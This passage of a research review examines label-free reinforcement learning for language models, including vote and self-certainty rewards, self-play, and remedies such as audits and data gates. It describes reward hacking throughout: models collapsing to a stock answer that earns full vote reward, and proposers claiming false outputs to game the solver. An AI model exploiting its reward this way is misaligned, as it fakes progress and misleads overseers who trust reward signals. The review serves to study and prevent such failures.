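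*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that collapse to a stock answer under voting barely reduces a model's coding ability, whereas collapse under certainty rewards does reduce it. This is plausible given the responses about sucrose and the wheel, where the reasoning is intact and only the final answer is wrong. A programming test doesn't ask for a boxed number, so the habit of giving the stock answer may never appear. The model that wrote "espionage" before its answer is unlikely to have kept its coding ability, though Shafayat and colleagues report no coding tests of it. Two models can therefore both fall to almost zero accuracy on mathematics after losing very different amounts of general ability.

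Voting can also strengthen tendencies unrelated to correctness. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues report in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that when harmful prompts enter the unlabelled data, voting makes a relatively safe model safer and a vulnerable model more harmful, and reasoning gets worse in both cases.

### Which models and subjects hold up

Rahman and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and artificial graph problems. With votes as the reward, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept its gains, in both mathematics and science. It had been trained on a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics with either votes or self-certainty as the reward, even though its training rewards rose.

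Fang et al. and Zhao et al. had reported small gains for the same Llama model trained on votes, but their runs were shorter. The gains of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B are little evidence of the quality of the votes, because the 7-billion-parameter version improves even with random rewards. It is more informative that the smaller model didn't collapse.

To find out what protects a model, Rahman and colleagues trained models on only eight problems with gold rewards and measured how quickly the reward saturated. They define saturation as the first update at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its highest value.

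| Model | Updates to saturation, mathematics | Updates to saturation, science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 268 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 61 |

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 by the time it saturated on the eight mathematics problems, and Llama had gained 10.8. Rahman and colleagues interpret fast saturation as a sign that the model has memorised the eight answers without learning a better method.

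A test that replaced a share of the gold answers with the model's own most common wrong answer supports this interpretation. Such a label amounts to a wrong vote that never changes. On mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved when 70% of the labels were wrong. Llama did worse once half were wrong. On mathematics, its training reward rose almost equally fast whatever share of the labels was wrong, so it apparently learned wrong answers almost as easily as right ones.

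The models' responses differed in a similar way. Rahman and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model judge whether the reasoning in each response supported its final answer. On mathematics, Llama more often reached a correct answer through reasoning that didn't justify it. Its responses were more varied than those of the Qwen models, so a lack of variety can't explain its poor results. The judge's reliability is less certain, because Rahman and colleagues checked its agreement with other models on only 16 responses.

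They then tried to fix the problem before reinforcement learning by giving Llama-3.2-3B up to two kinds of extra training. One used 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and the other used solutions to 43,500 problems, with the full reasoning included in only some runs. When they trained these models on votes, only those that had seen the full reasoning improved substantially, and those that had also seen the mathematical text improved most. This is the best evidence that preparation matters, because the compared models share an architecture and original pre-training. But the standard run in this study lasted 496 updates, and Qwen2.5-3B collapsed on science only after 500, so the prepared Llama models might also have collapsed with longer training.

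He et al. found that preparation had a similar effect when they trained four models on DAPO using votes as rewards. Almost all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards were wrong by update 200, and almost all of Llama-3.1-8B's were wrong by update 40. A version of the Llama model with supervised fine-tuning improved at first but later collapsed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did best, with more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout.

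This last model is also the one Jin and colleagues trained on code, where every certainty reward cut its responses to about a seventh of their original length or less within 100 updates. The preparation that kept votes accurate on mathematics did not protect the model from certainty rewards on code. Both the subject and the reward changed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward, but it agrees with Rahman and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was stable with votes and collapsed with self-certainty on the same mathematics problems.

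Training on more problems can help with gold rewards but lead to reward hacking with votes. Rahman and colleagues found that, with gold rewards, Qwen models learned about as much mathematics from eight problems as from 2,048, while Llama needed at least 512 to improve much. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with votes for 600 updates on sets of different sizes, it stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but exploited the reward on 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on a small set, the 30 questions of AIME 2024. Small sets give less protection with certainty rewards. On 279 programming problems, response length still collapsed, though later than on the full training set, and accuracy with self-certainty fell from 16% to 10%.

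### Warning signs that need no labels

Real label-free training has no gold answers to measure accuracy against, so a developer would have to detect a collapse another way. He and colleagues propose the Model Collapse Step, the update at which fewer than 1% of the vote rewards agree with gold rewards. If every rollout answers 0 and the correct answer is 12, the vote gives each rollout a reward of 1 where gold would give 0, so none of the rewards agree. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on gold rewards. Measuring the collapse step for all seven takes about a sixth as many tokens as training them on gold rewards.

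They write that this measure requires no gold answers, but its definition compares each reward with a gold reward. It can help a developer who has some labelled problems choose a starting model, but it can't be used to warn of problems during training without labels.

Other signs need only the model's outputs and probabilities.

| Sign | Runs that showed it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The vote reward jumps | Shafayat and colleagues on DAPO; Rahman and colleagues on science | On 32 problems, the reward in He and colleagues' runs approached 1 without a collapse |
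| KL divergence from the starting model rises sharply | Shafayat and colleagues on DAPO | No study gives a threshold that applies to other models |
| Unrelated prompts get the same answer | Shafayat and colleagues; Rahman and colleagues; Fang and colleagues | It may become obvious only after accuracy has fallen |
| The final answer contradicts the reasoning | Rahman and colleagues; Fang and colleagues | Someone, or another model, must read the responses |
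| Responses become much shorter | Jin and colleagues with all four rewards; He and colleagues with whole-output probability | Zuo and colleagues saw responses shrink while accuracy rose |
| Repetition increases | He and colleagues with both entropy rewards; Jin and colleagues | The increase can be small even when accuracy falls a lot |

Entropy is harder to use because it can fall or rise. It fell faster under votes than under gold rewards in He and colleagues' runs, and it fell almost to zero under Jin and colleagues' certainty rewards. But the collapsed model in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment produced nearly random text, which has very high entropy, and Wilson and colleagues also saw entropy rise late in their vote run. An alarm triggered only by falling entropy would not have detected the stock answer of 1.

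When the reward comes from voting, the most specific sign of reward hacking is probably the same answer appearing on unrelated prompts. A developer could measure the share of all rollouts in a batch that give the batch's most common answer. Agreement among rollouts for one prompt is harder to interpret because the reward encourages it and it may reflect learning, but learning would not explain agreement across 16 unrelated problems unless they happen to share an answer.

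This count would not detect a model that settles on a different wrong answer for each prompt. Its responses could be of normal length and contain no repetition, and its answers would vary between problems, as correct answers do. The sharpening theorem predicts this outcome wherever the initial majority answer is wrong. Detecting it would require some gold answers or another independent check.

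## Experiments on preventing or delaying collapse

Researchers have tried to prevent collapse by stopping training before it occurs, changing the labels or the problems, counting the votes differently, and checking answers against something outside the policy. Most of these remedies raise accuracy over a limited run, but plain voting also raises it before failing.

### Stopping at the peak

Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and used them to decide when to stop training on votes. Accuracy peaked at almost the same update on every test set, so the checkpoint that did best on the 174 problems was also close to the best on the other test sets. Stopping there avoids the collapse but doesn't make longer training possible. In this run, the selected checkpoint would have about 75% of the accuracy that training on gold rewards eventually reached.

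The labels could also go directly into training. Qwen models needed only a handful of labelled problems in Rahman and colleagues' experiments, so training on the 174 problems with their gold labels might work as well as voting with early stopping. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct needed far more than 174, so early stopping is probably the better use of the labels for that model.

The Model Collapse Step has a different purpose, choosing a starting model. He et al. measured it for seven models, using settings that speed up collapse. Three models collapsed after 14 to 22 updates and four after 112 to 195, and the ranking changed little under other settings. The collapse step predicted gains from gold training better than a common alternative, which compares how often a model succeeds at least once in 256 attempts with how often it succeeds in one. That alternative is also unreliable on multiple-choice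 questions, because a model can get almost any of them right by guessing enough times. But developers can't use the collapse step to decide when to stop an ordinary run, because ordinary runs collapse later and nearly all the rewards are already wrong by the time of collapse.

### Fixed and slowly changing labels

Shafayat and colleagues also had the model vote once on every problem before training and stored the winning answers. They then rewarded the model for matching those answers, still using new rollouts for each update. Training was much more stable than with votes from the current model, and accuracy was comparable.

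Fixed labels remove most of the reward for giving every problem the same answer. A policy that always answers 1, for example, earns a reward only on problems whose label is 1. However, training can never correct a wrong label, and the reward can still rise while accuracy falls, as it did when Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama model on fixed wrong answers.

Fixed votes did much worse in He and colleagues' test, perhaps because it also reused the same outdated rollouts.

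Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried a compromise in which the labels come from a vote among answers from a teacher, a slowly changing copy of the policy. After each update, the teacher's weights move a fraction of the way towards the policy's, starting at 1% and falling to about 0.01%. If the policy stayed fixed, the teacher would close half the distance to it in 69 updates at 1%, but would need about 6,900 at 0.01%, so the labels hardly change late in the run.

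The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 after training on DAPO-14k, the 14,100 English problems in DAPO.

| Model | Before | Current votes | Frozen teacher | Slow teacher | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 72.4% | 78.6% | 78.0% | 80.6% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.2% | 73.4% | n/a | 77.8% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 39.2% | 42.8% | 45.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% |

The slow teacher beat current votes by 2 to 7 points. The smallest gap is within the error of a 500-question test, but the evidence is clearer on GSM8K, where Qwen3-4B-Base scored 64.1% after training on current votes and 91.9% after training with the slow teacher. The slow teacher also beat the frozen one, which fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that old labels deliver less of the gold update than current ones.

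These runs lasted about 300 updates of 128 problems each, or nearly three passes through the data. Training on current votes or on either of two certainty rewards collapsed in that time, but training with the slow teacher did not. A stock answer earns little reward until the teacher also gives it, so the delay should help suppress the answer while it is still rare. But the teacher eventually follows any lasting change in the policy, and 300 updates are too few to tell whether the method prevents collapse or only postpones it, especially since He and colleagues' most stable vote run took about 1,000 updates to collapse.

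### Easier problems

Stock answers are most likely to win the vote on hard problems, so Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems. They selected them in two ways: by the untrained model's accuracy, and, without gold answers, by how often its rollouts agreed.

With either selection, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for three passes without collapsing and reached about the same accuracy as a model trained with gold rewards on all of DAPO. Plain voting had collapsed during one pass through the whole set, which takes as many updates (about 1,090) as three passes through a third of it. Qwen3-14B-Base also remained stable on the same problems, although the smaller model had selected them.

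Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that the model could still collapse with longer training. The vote reward quickly approached 1 and then settled at about 0.9, so most rollouts already agreed and the model had little left to learn from the votes. Training on easy problems may protect against collapse partly by making the updates smaller.

The method is called curriculum learning, but the model never moves on to the harder problems. A full curriculum would eventually have to add those problems, which are the ones where giving stock answers increases the reward. Its success would depend on whether the model had by then learned enough to give the right answers consistently.

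### Small datasets and repeated errors

In experiments by He and colleagues, training was most stable on the smallest sets of problems. Every run lasted 600 updates of 32 problems each, so the smallest sets were also repeated the most. This result is puzzling because Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when training returns to the same prompts.

| Problems in the set | Times the model saw each problem | Result |
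|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | about 38 | Reward hacking |
| 16,384 | about 1 | Reward hacking |

Training on 32 problems remained stable with all three random seeds, while the model trained on 512 problems exploited the reward with all three. He et al. suggest that a model can learn 32 answers separately, without changing how it responds to other problems. After 600 updates, KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The difference fits their explanation, but smaller updates could also account for it.

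An experiment on problems chosen to produce wrong votes supports the idea that the errors do not spread to other problems. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the untrained model usually favoured a wrong answer, with more than 40% of its 64 rollouts agreeing. After 100 updates, none of the votes was right and the model was becoming more certain of its wrong answers, yet its accuracy on two competition sets had improved. It may have learned to finish its answers or format them properly, which would help on any problem, but it had not started giving the same wrong answer on every problem.

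Errors can accumulate on the training problems without causing a general collapse. They stop accumulating once the rollouts agree, because a unanimous vote does not change the policy. If the favoured answer has a probability of 99%, about 92% of groups of 8 rollouts are unanimous, compared with fewer than 1% at a probability of 50%. Rollouts soon agree on a small set of problems, whereas a large set keeps supplying problems on which they disagree, so the votes keep changing the policy. Shafayat and colleagues offer the same explanation for the stability they saw when training on the 30 questions of AIME 2024.

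The two findings would be compatible if repetition increases the error on each prompt while the small number of prompts limits how far the error spreads. An experimenter could test this by training on a set of 32 problems and replacing each one as soon as its rollouts agree. If this run collapsed while a run with a fixed set of 32 remained stable, the fixed set would be preventing collapse because its rollouts stop disagreeing. Measuring the coherence of the errors over several hundred updates, for sets of 32 and 512 problems, would show directly whether the errors build up in a common direction.

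Small training sets suit test-time training, where the goal is to answer a particular group of questions. When He and colleagues trained a model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, its accuracy rose and then levelled off, and the model also improved on AIME 2024. But the practical benefit may be small. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, the majority answer after test-time training was only modestly more accurate than a majority vote among the untrained model's rollouts, which requires no training.

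### Votes across different wordings

A wrong answer may depend on how a question is worded, while a correct method should work for any wording. One version of Co-rewarding, a method from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' paper of the same name, uses this idea. The policy answers an original question and a reworded one, and the most common answer to each becomes the label for the other. A separate, larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewords the questions, so the supervision is not entirely self-generated.

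After training on MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 93.7% on GSM8K with this method and 89.8% with plain voting on the original questions. But plain voting on both wordings, without exchanging labels, reached 93.5%, so almost all of the gain came from adding the reworded questions. Exchanging labels mattered more for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which scored 46.8% on MATH-500 with plain voting on the original questions, 48.0% with plain voting on both wordings and 50.2% with exchanged labels.

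This version of the method was stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO-14k. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the questions in MATH may be easier to reword in varied ways. A policy can still earn the full reward by answering 0 to every question, because it then gives the same answer to both wordings. Compared with the slow teacher alone, combining it with reworded questions raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen3-4B-Base by 1.4 points and lowered that of the Llama model by 1.2 points.

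Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Self-Harmony*, have the policy reword the question itself and choose the label by a harmonic mean. If an answer has a share $p$ of the rollouts for the original wording and $q$ for the new one, its score is

$$H=\frac{2pq}{p+q}.$$

The harmonic mean is low if either share is low. Suppose that 16 rollouts for each wording give these answers:

| Answer | Original wording | New wording | Both together | Harmonic mean |
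|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 10 | 2 | 12 | 0.21 |
| 15 (right) | 5 | 6 | 11 | 0.34 |
| Other answers, all different | 1 | 8 | 9 | at most 0.06 |

A vote among the rollouts for the original wording picks 12, and so does a vote among all 32 rollouts. The harmonic mean picks 15, the right answer, because the share of rollouts that answer 15 barely depends on the wording. For the original question, replacing the vote with the harmonic mean changes the advantage of each right rollout from −0.63 to +0.69, before any division by the standard deviation.

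The rule works here because I have placed the stable shares on the right answer.

If 12 were the right answer, the same rule would reject a correct majority answer. Wang, Huang and colleagues report that correct answers were more consistent across wordings in every model they tested, and they assume this in their proof that the harmonic mean beats voting. The rule would still select a wrong answer if a misconception led the model to it under both wordings, and a stock answer given to both wordings would get the highest possible score.

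### Votes weighted by confidence or judgment

Other methods keep the original question but use more information than the vote count. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, propose SCOPE, which gives more weight to answers whose reasoning steps the model was confident about. It also divides the rollouts into subgroups and finds a separate consensus in each, so training can reward more than one answer. They report relative improvements of 8.1% on AMC and 13.1% on AIME 2025, the latter of which would raise an accuracy of 20% to only 22.6%.

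Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give every common answer a partial reward. If answer $a$ appears in $n_a$ of $M$ rollouts, and $u_a$ is the average token entropy of those rollouts, then

$$\hat p(a)=\frac{n_a/(u_a+\epsilon)}{\sum_b n_b/(u_b+\epsilon)},\qquad r(a)=\hat p(a)+\alpha\left(1-\frac{n_a}{M}\right)(1-u_a).$$

The first term favours frequent and confident answers, and the second is a bonus for rare and confident ones. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. The method also discards very rare answers.

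In their example, a wrong answer appears 7 times and the right one 4 times. With 16 rollouts and equal entropy, the wrong answer's reward is higher by $\frac{3}{16}(1-\alpha(1-u))$, which is always positive, so the bonus narrows the gap but can't reverse it. If the right answer has half the entropy, its weight in the first term is 8 to the wrong answer's 7, and it gets the higher reward. The method can therefore favor a correct minority answer only if the model is more confident in it, and it would favor a confident wrong minority answer in the same way.

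Accuracy on AIME 2024 was higher than with plain voting, rising from 15.8% to 19.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 24.0% to 26.3% for Qwen3-1.7B. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each gain amounts to about one question. On MATH-500, the gains were 0.6 and 1.4 points, respectively. Du and colleagues also tested the version of Co-rewarding that uses reworded questions, and it did slightly worse than plain voting in nine of ten comparisons. The advantage Zhang and colleagues found for this version may therefore depend on the training setup.

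Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, a different paper with the same main title, replace vote counting with a choice made by the model. Their method takes one rollout for each distinct answer, summarises its reasoning, and has the model choose the most plausible candidate as the label. An answer that appears once is therefore considered equally with one that appears ten times. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 29.1% to 55.8%. This gain was 9.1 points larger than with plain voting, a difference of about three questions.

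This turns voting into a form of self-judging, so the result depends on how well the model judges its own answers. Its judgments may change if it has to answer the question first. The judge also can't choose the right answer unless at least one rollout gives it, so if every rollout answers 0, the judge can only choose 0.

Self-Harmony, SCOPE and the methods of Du and Wu are designed for test-time training, often on small sets where even plain voting tends to remain stable. Their gains suggest better labels are possible, but provide little evidence about whether the methods would prevent a collapse over 1,000 updates on a large set. Under all four methods, a policy that gives the same answer to every question can still earn the full reward.

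### Checks outside the policy

An independent check tests each answer against the problem, so a wrong answer earns no reward for being common. Suppose a question asks for the solution of $2x+3=11$, and five of eight rollouts answer 5, two answer 4 and one answers 6. A majority vote rewards 5, while a program that substitutes each answer into the equation rewards only 4. A stock answer of 0 would fail this check even if all eight rollouts gave it. The policy still has to find the right answer occasionally, because there is no update if every rollout fails.

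A vote can also give more weight to rollouts whose calculations are confirmed by running code. If each confirmed rollout counts three times, two of them outvote five unconfirmed ones. But running code only shows what the code computes, not whether it solves the right problem, and the check is independent only to the extent that its errors differ from the policy's. If the policy misreads "at least two" as "exactly two" and then writes the checking program itself, the program may repeat the mistake and confirm the wrong answer.

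He et al. tested a check that is only partly independent. In their Countdown task, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, such as $3\times5+7$ for 22. Checking an expression takes a few operations, whereas finding one may take many attempts. They trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 of these problems, with the policy judging whether its own expressions were correct. On 1,000 held-out problems, both models did better with this reward than with average log-probability as the reward.

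Around update 200, the judge's verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them. Their accuracy then recovered, and they matched the ground truth more than half the time while the true reward kept rising. He and colleagues see this as evidence of resistance to reward hacking. It shows that an exploit need not lead to collapse, but a judge that may be wrong nearly half the time is a weak safeguard. The smaller base model also learned with only one of two checking prompts, while an instruction-tuned version learned with both and rose from above 60% to above 80% accuracy. Countdown is also unusually easy to check, since a short program could check answers without error.

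### Occasional audits with true labels

Even a fully independent check can accept wrong answers, for example when tests miss some of the inputs on which a program fails. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies continued training against such a check. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the check accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the check never rejects a right answer, accuracy is $p(1-q)$. When $p$ rises from 60% to 90% and $q$ from 50% to 80%, the reward rises by half while accuracy falls from 30% to 18%.

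One paper proves that no analysis of the training record alone can reliably detect that accepted answers are wrong. The record contains the prompts, responses, rewards and model parameters, which would all be identical if every accepted answer were right. The theorem covers a fixed check, but the same reasoning applies to votes, which are also computed without the true answers. Warning signs such as repeating the same answer across unrelated problems work only because a developer already knows that unrelated problems rarely share an answer.

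Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, which reveal whether some of the accepted answers are correct. The obvious correction is to make the audited wrong answers less probable, but because all answers share the same parameters, this can also suppress right ones. They remove the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient $g$:

$$u=-\lambda\left(I-\frac{gg^\top}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\right)\nabla p_{\text{audited errors}},$$

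where $\lambda$ sets the strength. To first order, the remaining correction doesn't change how many answers the check accepts. If it lowers the share of accepted wrong answers from 30% to 25%, the share of right answers must rise by the same 5 points.

One experiment tested audits on Qwen2-0.5B with a task that required replacing every digit in a sequence. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, 99.4% of answers passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct. The share of correct answers was 97.2% when every passing answer was audited and 95.2% when a random quarter of them were.

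The result is strong, but the experiment was short and its conditions favoured audits. The model had learned the exploit before reinforcement learning began, so the audits found many examples of a single, simple error from the start. A rare exploit could escape a random audit for longer. The assumption that correct answers always pass also fails under majority voting, which rejects a correct answer whenever it is in the minority. Auditing a quarter of the problems in a run on DAPO would take about 4,350 reference answers, 25 times as many as Shafayat and colleagues used for early stopping.

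## Self-play experiments in which the model also writes the problems

Most of the runs described so far used problems people had written, and nearly every problem had one correct answer. In data-free training, the model also writes the problems. This removes the need for outside data but lets the model influence the questions on which its answers are compared. A vote that is usually right on textbook problems may be much less reliable on problems the model has learned to write because they earn a high reward.

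### The loop of proposer and solver

In self-play, a proposer writes a problem, a solver answers it several times, and some procedure scores the answers. The solver's reward depends on those scores, and the proposer's reward depends on how difficult the solver found the problem. Difficulty matters because a problem that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong produces no update under GRPO. The trainer updates both roles and repeats the loop.

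Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train two copies of one base model in these roles, without any problems or answers from people. The solver gets a majority-vote reward. Let $\hat p$ be the share of the solver's rollouts that agree with the majority answer. The proposer's reward, as Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) write it in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, is

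$$r_{\text{proposer}} = 1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|-\lambda\cdot(\text{repetition penalty}).$$

The reward is highest when half the rollouts agree, and the penalty discourages duplicate questions. R-Zero also filters out problems whose solve rate falls outside a fixed band, according to *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026). According to Yu and colleagues, *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) likewise rewards the solver for matching the majority and the proposer for problems of intermediate difficulty.

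*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a Python program and an input, and an executor runs the program and records the output. The solver then predicts the output, finds an input that would produce it, or reconstructs the program from examples and a short description. The proposer's reward is $1-\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the solver's average success rate, except that it is zero when $\bar r$ is 0. Only the problems are self-generated. The solver trains on gold rewards because the executor supplies the answers.

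Both methods raise benchmark scores. Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero improved Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.49 points on mathematics and 7.54 on general reasoning. Absolute Zero raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on six mathematics tests from 27.5% to 38.4%, although it trained the model only on code.

Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 41.9% on nine benchmarks that Yu and colleagues compiled. Training raised the average to 48.2% with R-Zero and 46.9% with Absolute Zero, so voting did no visible harm over a short run. But nearly a third of R-Zero's gain came from GSM8K, where its score rose from 72.6% to 90.6%, perhaps partly through better formatting. The comparison also mixes sources, because Yu and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves and took the Absolute Zero figures from another paper.

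### Full reward for a problem with no answer

Rollouts can disagree because a problem is hard, ambiguous or unanswerable, and R-Zero's reward for the proposer doesn't distinguish between these cases. For example, the question "Two positive whole numbers add up to 10. What is their product?" has five possible answers. If four of eight rollouts assume the numbers are equal and answer 25, while the other four split among 24, 21 and 16, the proposer gets the full reward because half the rollouts agree.

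The table compares this problem with three others, leaving out the repetition penalty. The last column applies Absolute Zero's formula to the same rollouts.

| Problem and rollouts | Agreement | Proposer's reward in R-Zero | Proposer's reward in Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer; 4 of 8 rollouts right, the rest scattered | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| One answer; 7 of 8 right | 88% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
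| One answer; 4 of 8 share the same mistake, none right | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| No single answer; 4 of 8 say 25 | 50% | 1 | No true answer to compare with |

The filter doesn't help here, because any band that suits this reward must include 50%. The solver then trains on the faulty problem. Rollouts that answered 25 have an advantage of +0.5 and the others −0.5, before any division by the standard deviation, so the solver learns to make an assumption that the question doesn't justify. The problem in the third row is worse, because it has a right answer and the update moves the solver towards a wrong one.

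The exploit has a natural limit. As the solver settles on 25, agreement approaches 100% and the proposer's reward for this kind of question falls to zero. To keep earning a high reward, the proposer has to find new questions to which the solver gives differing answers, and these may be hard or faulty.

The majority answers probably also become less reliable as the questions get harder. Yu and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro, a stronger model, answer questions from different stages of an R-Zero run, and treated its answers as correct. Qwen3-8B-Base got a larger share of the later questions wrong. The solver was improving at the same time, so this doesn't directly measure the accuracy of the majority answers. It also doesn't show how many questions had no valid answer, because Gemini's answer always counted as correct.

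### Separating the data gate from the reward

A data gate determines which of the proposer's problems the solver trains on. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the gate separately from the two rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write short Python programs and predict their output, in runs of up to 700 steps. Each step used 8 prompts per role and 16 rollouts per prompt, with a KL coefficient of 0.01.

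In some runs the solver got a gold reward, computed from the executor's output. In others its reward was the share of the 16 rollouts that gave the same answer, so an answer that appeared five times earned 5/16. Unlike a majority-vote reward, this share gives partial credit to less common answers, but both the share and the majority-vote reward reach their maximum when every rollout agrees.

The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's accuracy over eight attempts. One version measured accuracy against the executor's output, and the other against the output the proposer claimed for its own program. The proposer can exploit the second version by claiming a wrong output. If a program prints 7 and the proposer claims it prints 12, a solver that always answers 7 scores zero and the proposer gets the full reward.

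With the strict gate, a program entered the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without it, every readable response entered. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in an artificial language that the model had not seen in pre-training. The language has 15 operators, and every accepted expression has exactly one whole-number value.

| Proposer's accuracy measure | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on the artificial language |
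|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | about 14% | about 53% |
| True output | Gold | Strict | 71% | 61% |
| True output | Agreement | Strict | 67% | 63% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Strict | 67% | 60% |
| True output | Gold | None | 0.2% | 50% |
| Claimed output | Gold | None | 0.6% | 58% |
| True output | Agreement | None | 0.2% | 38% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | None | 0.7% | 18% |

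On Python, the model learned in every run with the gate and collapsed in every run without it. In the two ungated runs that rewarded agreement, the gap between agreement and true accuracy reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, which means almost all the rollouts agreed on wrong answers. The same thing happens when a model trained on a fixed set of problems ends up giving the same answer to every problem.

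The ungated runs with gold rewards failed differently. According to Pu and colleagues, the pool filled with programs whose output depended on random ordering, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects. The executor still returned an output, but the solver could not have worked it out from the program.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable and that no reward can do so without one. Their results on the artificial language support only a weaker version of the second claim. In that language, the two ungated runs with gold rewards stayed close to their starting accuracy, and only the runs that rewarded agreement fell. Pu and colleagues explain that the language itself acts as a gate because its expressions can't be ambiguous. If so, a gold reward needs problems with definite answers, whether or not a separate filter supplies them.

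The gains with the gate are also less certain on the artificial language. Each figure comes from 150 test problems and has a standard error of about 4 points, while the gated runs improved by 7 to 10.

### A gate that leaks

Pu and colleagues then let the gate admit a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the programs that failed its test. They used the agreement reward and the proposer that relied on its own claims.

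| Failed programs admitted | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0% | Accuracy 67.4%; gap between agreement and true accuracy 0.16 |
| 5% | Accuracy 66.8%; gap 0.44 |
| 20% | Accuracy 65.1% |
| 40% | Accuracy 0.4% |

The gap in training widened long before test accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only test accuracy would have had little warning. The collapse took even longer to appear in a broader set of tests, where the average at a leak of 40% was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%.

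The share of bad problems the solver sees can be much higher than the leak rate. Suppose that only 20 of every 100 proposals are valid. A leak of 5% admits 4 of the 80 faulty programs, which then make up 17% of the new problems. A leak of 40% admits 32, which make up 62%. The true proportions depend on how many proposals fail, which changes as the proposer learns.

Pu and colleagues compare this result with a theorem about noisy checkers, which predicts that learning reverses only when a checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Their gate admitted every valid program and 40% of the faulty ones, well short of that threshold, yet accuracy collapsed. They suggest that faulty problems multiply because they influence what the proposer writes next. This is plausible, but the theorem concerns reward errors on a fixed set of problems. Admitting an ambiguous program is a different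 kind of error, because the program may have no right answer for the solver to learn.

In another run, Pu and colleagues used the strict gate for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. Accuracy was 42.0% at step 450, compared with 67.4% under the strict gate, and had recovered only to 48.1% by step 500. Oddly, a leak that hardly affected accuracy when present from the start did so much damage when it began later. They report no repeated runs, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

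### Why access to true answers might speed up collapse

When there was no gate and the solver was rewarded for agreement among its rollouts, training on Python collapsed faster if the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that such a proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's rollouts easily agree. The solver's reward then reinforces the agreed answer whether or not it is correct.

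The reward formula makes part of this argument plausible. If a confusing program produces 16 different answers, each earns 1/16, so every advantage is zero and the solver doesn't change. If six rollouts agree on the answer to a cleaner program and the other ten all differ, each of the six earns 6/16 and has a positive advantage. A proposer that writes more programs of the second kind gives the solver more updates towards agreement.

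But this doesn't explain why the consensus was wrong. With the gate in place, training on the same proposer and solver rewards reached 67% accuracy, so clean programs alone can't have caused the collapse. Pu and colleagues also write elsewhere that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with clean tasks producing agreement fastest.

The evidence is also thin. Both ungated Python runs ended near zero and differed only in how quickly they got there. On the artificial language, the run whose proposer used true outputs ended at 38%, well above the run whose proposer used its own claims, which ended at 18%. The safer conclusion is that giving the proposer true answers doesn't protect a solver whose own reward doesn't depend on them.

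### Whether a strict gate would be enough elsewhere

The main reason for doubt is that training on votes collapsed even on DAPO, a fixed set of problems with known answers. Most of these problems should pass any test of whether a definite answer exists, so removing ambiguous problems evidently doesn't make voting safe on every subject.

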